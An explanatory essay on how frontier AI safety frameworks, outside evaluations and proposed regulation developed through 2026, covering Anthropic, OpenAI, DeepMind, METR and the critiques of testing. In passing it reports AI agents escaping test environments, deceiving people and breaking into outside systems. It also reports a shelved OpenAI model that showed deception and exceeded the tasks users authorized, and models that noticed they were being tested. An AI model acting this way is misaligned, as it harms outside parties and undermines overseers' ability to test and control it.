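Twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments by February 2025, when the frameworks they promised were due, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Nvidia was one of the four late signers.

Eleven of the 20 companies published a policy or a draft before the summit closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before the Seoul meeting, and the American startup Magic and the South Korean company Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the summit's last ten days or the days just before it. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all eleven, and METR added Nvidia in March, bringing its count to twelve.

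At that point METR had found nothing published by IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Mistral in Paris, or the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. These eight gaps mattered less than they might seem to, because the leading American developers had all published. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later built GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability was not far behind that of American models.

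Some of the published frameworks would block few models. Meta committed to halt development of a model only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. That commitment probably would not apply to a dangerous model that only matched a rival's product.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 policy, which had four grades of risk, with a new *Preparedness Framework* that kept only two thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could open new routes to such harm. Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

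The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved other dangers, such as self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests, to a list of research subjects without thresholds.

The most disputed addition was a clause on competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause in 2024. The conditions make OpenAI's version fairly narrow, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. The company also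 softened its promise of outside scrutiny. It had promised audits by independent third parties, and now promises outside tests when it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available.

Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February and September 2025. In February it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a vaguer escape clause than OpenAI's. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI had just dropped, and began to address models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct them or shut them down. It also extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, but did not commit to having an outsider check the results.

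### The first thresholds to take effect

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, an approach close to the buffer that Karnofsky had recommended. They included the constitutional classifiers that the US center and the UK institute attacked, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

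Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its filters, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing illustrates the problem with letting a company write its own standard.

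OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Both companies had their safeguards ready at launch, so neither threshold visibly delayed a product.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first scaling policy, in September 2023, that its safety levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer quotes the full sentence.

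Anthropic first loosened how it measured risk. In October 2024 it dropped its prespecified tests and sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Instead, it would make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic also admitted in its notes on the revision that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of others.

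On February 10, 2026, Anthropic explained why it thought Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strict requirements are in the second group. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), justifies this split on the grounds that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

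One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. A board member defended the new flexibility as better than being tied to the mast, though that kind of constraint is arguably the purpose of a conditional commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but stresses that the company lowered none of its existing protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

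Anthropic kept a promise to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
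- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

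| | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Dangerous abilities, sorted into levels | Weapons help, misaligned AI in sensitive roles, and automated research | High or Critical ability in three areas | Critical capability levels, including manipulation |
| Consequence | No training or release without the required safeguards | Publish the risk and justify going ahead; delay only in the two situations above | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | No release until a company body accepts the safety case |
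| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Required for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | When OpenAI thinks it warranted | Not required |

Anthropic's policy became stronger on outside review. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. A reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost unredacted version and may publish criticism.

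### GPT-6.1 Astra

The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents left their test environments, slowed work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced temporary changes of pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

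Later that month OpenAI made the clearest decision yet to withhold a model because of test results. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

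The April 2025 framework contained no threshold for deception. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a standard it had not published, and less cautious managers could have released the model without breaking a public promise. Still, OpenAI tested a model before release and gave up the launch because of the results, which is what the moderates had wanted testing to achieve. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

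### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Ten days earlier, it had signed the White House accord calling for independent outside auditors. The company called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

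The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been fired over messages to METR that did break a rule on sensitive information. Neither the messages nor the investigation is public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or OpenAI applied it fairly. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, since evaluators handle trade secrets. But evaluators also need employees who will explain the data and mention what management left out. If staff cannot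 tell which conversations with METR might get them fired, they will probably tell METR less.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine the company much more closely that autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

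They were investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the company's July policy, Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, so a company moving at double speed would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

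METR published its answer on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. That index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

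The result depended on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

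Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, but credits the company for allowing the investigation.

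Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing the details of a faster research method could spread the acceleration that worries the evaluators. METR had secured the right to say that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to trust METR's reading of data that both METR and Anthropic researchers found hard to interpret.

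The access exposed a discrepancy in Anthropic's reporting. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

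METR had also criticized Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR considered the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because other tests supported it.

### The threshold and the delayed training run

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Ajeya Cotra of METR had drawn a stronger conclusion from the evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

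Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed matching safeguards before training or releasing such a model. Under the July 2026 version, it must pursue a list of security and monitoring projects and justify its decisions in its risk reports. Outside review is required for models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of its expectations, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers any existing model.

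Anthropic did delay its next model, but for other reasons. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

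The delay resembles the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, since the company judged its protections inadequate and waited. But its policy probably did not require it to wait, because its remaining promise depends on having a clear lead. Anthropic was unlikely to have one, since Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay.

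Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the law should leave states free to go further in most areas.

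Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The postponement is probably so much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues while the large training run waits. The estimate covers only timing, and the six weeks could still leave the next model harder to steal and better aligned, which was Amodei's stated purpose.

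## How advocates and critics of testing judged the record

Amodei's November call for a law on testing and audits was one of many proposals from people who thought the testing program needed to change. Some wanted to audit companies instead of testing models. Others thought Trump's Executive Order 14409 had narrowed the program too far and proposed fixes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, thought testing could never have been enough. Others wanted to put more effort into helping society withstand AI's harms.

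### From testing models to auditing companies

Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main drafter, was at first skeptical of regulating companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he feared locking the country into a bad arrangement, and his interviewer, Wiblin, quotes his view that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive." Ball also called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) proposed that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

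Supervising the whole company spares lawmakers from having to define a dangerous model in advance, which Biden's order did only crudely, by counting computing operations. It also suits the incidents of summer 2026, when agents attacked outsiders during tests, because a regulator can ask how the company runs its tests and uses its unreleased models. A rule about releases would not cover either activity.

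The approach would not cover a small company with a dangerous specialized model, a gap Governor Newsom had complained about in SB 1047. It also doesn't remove the need for tests, because once a law requires a company to control dangerous capabilities, someone has to find out whether its models have any. California's SB 53 leaves that testing to the companies.

Miles Brundage, who had hoped after the Paris summit that the Trump administration would accept light rules, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which opened in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier AI companies. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already buy, and the highest would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

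Under California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would approve private verifiers, and developers whose models they certified would gain some protection in lawsuits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects auditors to work like accounting firms, checking both a company's safety procedures and its compliance with the law. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify limits on developing models as well as on releasing them.

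Auditing has the political advantage of not depending on the US center, whose director, name and permission to publish all changed within a few months. But it has a conflict of interest, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is an exaggeration, since the UK institute also tests their models, but most private testing is done this way. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not need the companies' money.

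Desai (2026) raised the same problem about the White House accord, asking in Fortune who would audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from an accreditation rule. She still has a point, because the accord does not say who counts as an independent auditor.

Money is only part of the difficulty. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but still had to let the company redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators would produce meaningful oversight. An auditor with a legal right of access could at least refuse such terms.

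Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company hires an auditor on time, but not what the auditor may examine or publish. The auditors will also start work before the standards are due.

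California may settle some of these questions first, because SB 53 already gives an auditor a published framework to check, which the company must follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team that includes Ziosi, argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world.

### Repairs to Executive Order 14409

The most detailed plan for repairing the federal scheme is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu. Liu mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no outside expert could catch it.

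Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work. They therefore do not depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a model gets the designation. They would examine the models, and federal officials with security clearances would make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way.

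She also proposed that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The criteria would describe the functions a partner performs, so a bank or water utility could work out whether it qualified.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This argument addresses the expense better than the delay, since the assessors would need part of the government's 30 days. The centers would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government, since the NSA belongs to the department that sponsors several of the centers.

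The plan also would not settle what happens when testers find something alarming. The Brennan Center asked what officials would do if the 30 days ran out while they and the developer still disagreed about a flaw or how to fix it. The center argues that Congress should set testing standards and a clear leadership structure, because only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them.

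Ball thought the order was already too strong. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that a frontier model earns good margins only in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay cuts into the time a company has to recover its costs. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred or so companies the government might approve.

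Delay is a real drawback of testing. If a model has three good months, a 30-day wait could use up a third of them, although a company can overlap the review with its own tests. The Fable case is weaker evidence against testing, because Lutnick used export controls before the agencies had built the classified test. It is better evidence against letting officials act without a published standard. The Cognitive Revolution reported that Ball will build a team on frontier AI policy at OpenAI, so he will soon have a direct interest in the question.

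### Bills in Congress

The Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. It mentioned two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, though it mainly addresses discrimination. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models.

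Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The program would study loss of control as well as weapons, restoring a subject that both the Action Plan's list of tests and Trump's order left out.

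The senators would require testing without setting the result a model must achieve. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raised the same problem with a proposal that labs evaluate their internal models before using them to build new ones. He asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and generally prefers to apply existing laws, but supporters of mandatory testing still need to answer his questions.

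On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

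The case for involving a court is fairly strong after June, when a private letter from Lutnick took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. But the word "imminent" would make the power hard to use. A test for dangerous capabilities is supposed to give warning before anyone plans an attack, so a model could cross Karnofsky's biological tripwire when no particular catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchasing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the blueprint, objects that these measures look like a list of duties but are steps in a sequence, and that OpenAI left out the first ones. Creating a government body able to run and compare the tests is presumably one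 of the missing steps. OpenAI had separately asked for more money and support for the US center.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, doubt that patches of this kind will work, comparing them to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make each later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency and address older problems in the markets for data and cloud computing. That would provide a firmer foundation, but it would take far longer than giving the US center a statute and a budget.

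### Capabilities that are harder to measure

All these proposals assume that testers can find out what a model can do. On November 20, METR reported that this was getting harder. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

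METR's earlier tests had become too easy. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, the few it fails give little evidence of how much further its ability extends.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured at that point was about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative." She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR's task set was nearly saturated, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

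If a law required stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 24 hours, Opus 4.6 might have been at less than a quarter of that limit or at nearly three times it. That range covers about 13 months of progress at the doubling rate METR reported in November. Harder tasks would narrow it only until models caught up. If evaluators wrote tasks eight times as long as their current ones, that would take three doublings, or about 11 months.

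Other analysts found further trouble with the exact numbers:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 turned out to be much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
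- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates converted to METR's scale with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the two companies observed in their own work.

Naam's figures suggest that a benchmark threshold could take effect long before a model is useful in practice, while a saturated test could fail to detect a capable model. It is easier to establish how fast models are improving than how capable they are, so a rule might instead respond to the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is already based partly on speed, but METR's estimates of the company's acceleration fell above or below that threshold depending on the method.

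Open-ended work is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So evaluators cannot yet rely on models to write harder tests to replace the ones that models are outgrowing. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors have the same problem, because the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

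Supporters of thresholds can reply that Karnofsky's scheme never needed exact measurements because it included a buffer. This reply works only while the buffer is narrow. If the margin of error covers a year's progress, a cautious regulator would have to restrict many models that are probably harmless, and companies could reasonably object. The burden of proof then matters more than the number, because an uncertain result favors release if officials must prove danger and delay if the company must prove safety.

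### The case that testing was never enough

MIRI's objection to testing would hold however precise the tests were. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers will get only one real attempt at controlling a superhuman AI. Developers can test a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, and no safe experiment can show how it will behave once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree to stop developing such AI.

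Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that strong warning signs would probably come before a catastrophe. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support both to him and to Yudkowsky and Soares. Agents deceived people and broke into outside systems well before they could cause a catastrophe, so there was a warning. But the newer Claude models that behaved better also wrote more often that they were being tested, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to make testing unreliable. Christiano also objected to a pause in the West alone, but that objection does not apply to MIRI's proposal for an international agreement.

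Yoshua Bengio moved further from the companies during these two years. He had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and helped write the European code of practice. In an open letter in Transformer on October 8, 2026, he urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He no longer expected governments to regulate sufficiently in time.

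Bengio wrote in the same letter that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT then convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, and he decided to work on reducing its risks.

Bengio conceded that people who stay have a real reason to, since they have far more information and resources than the public. This is the best objection to his advice, because OpenAI's own staff found the deception that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and outside evaluators depend on insiders' help. Jasper Jackson, whose view was closer to Bengio's, wrote in Transformer that scrapping the model looked like a good call but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Bengio has a stake in where safety researchers go. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told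 readers that it lacked people like them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August but still thought outside evaluation was worthwhile, and he joined METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that Bengio and Hinton had joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make breaches public.

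### Resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI companies and their fiercest critics both wrongly assume that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome every practical obstacle. The companies therefore race to build it, while the critics concentrate on slowing it down. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organizations will adapt much more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects.

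They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping one company's model off the market protects people only briefly, and society needs defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses. One such defense is screening orders for dangerous genetic material, which a weapon-maker would still need after getting instructions from an unrestricted model. They call such resilience the most neglected defense, and the American record supports this view. A year after the Action Plan recommended stricter screening, the Wilson Center found no public sign of the new rules.

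Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet. They already thought AI could be transformative, but their emphasis has since shifted. They are starting a research organization to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, so that society gets early warning. In their first experiments, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers, which fits METR's findings on judgment.

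*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay by oliviahelens, argues that people like the essay's idea mainly because they would like it to be true, and that work on governance and alignment is urgent. Another problem with putting resilience first is that if organizations change slowly, they will also build defenses slowly. Many water plants and school districts already struggle to install software patches, and an attacker with a new model does not have to wait for them. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time," so their position leaves room for a rule that holds back a dangerous model while defenders prepare.
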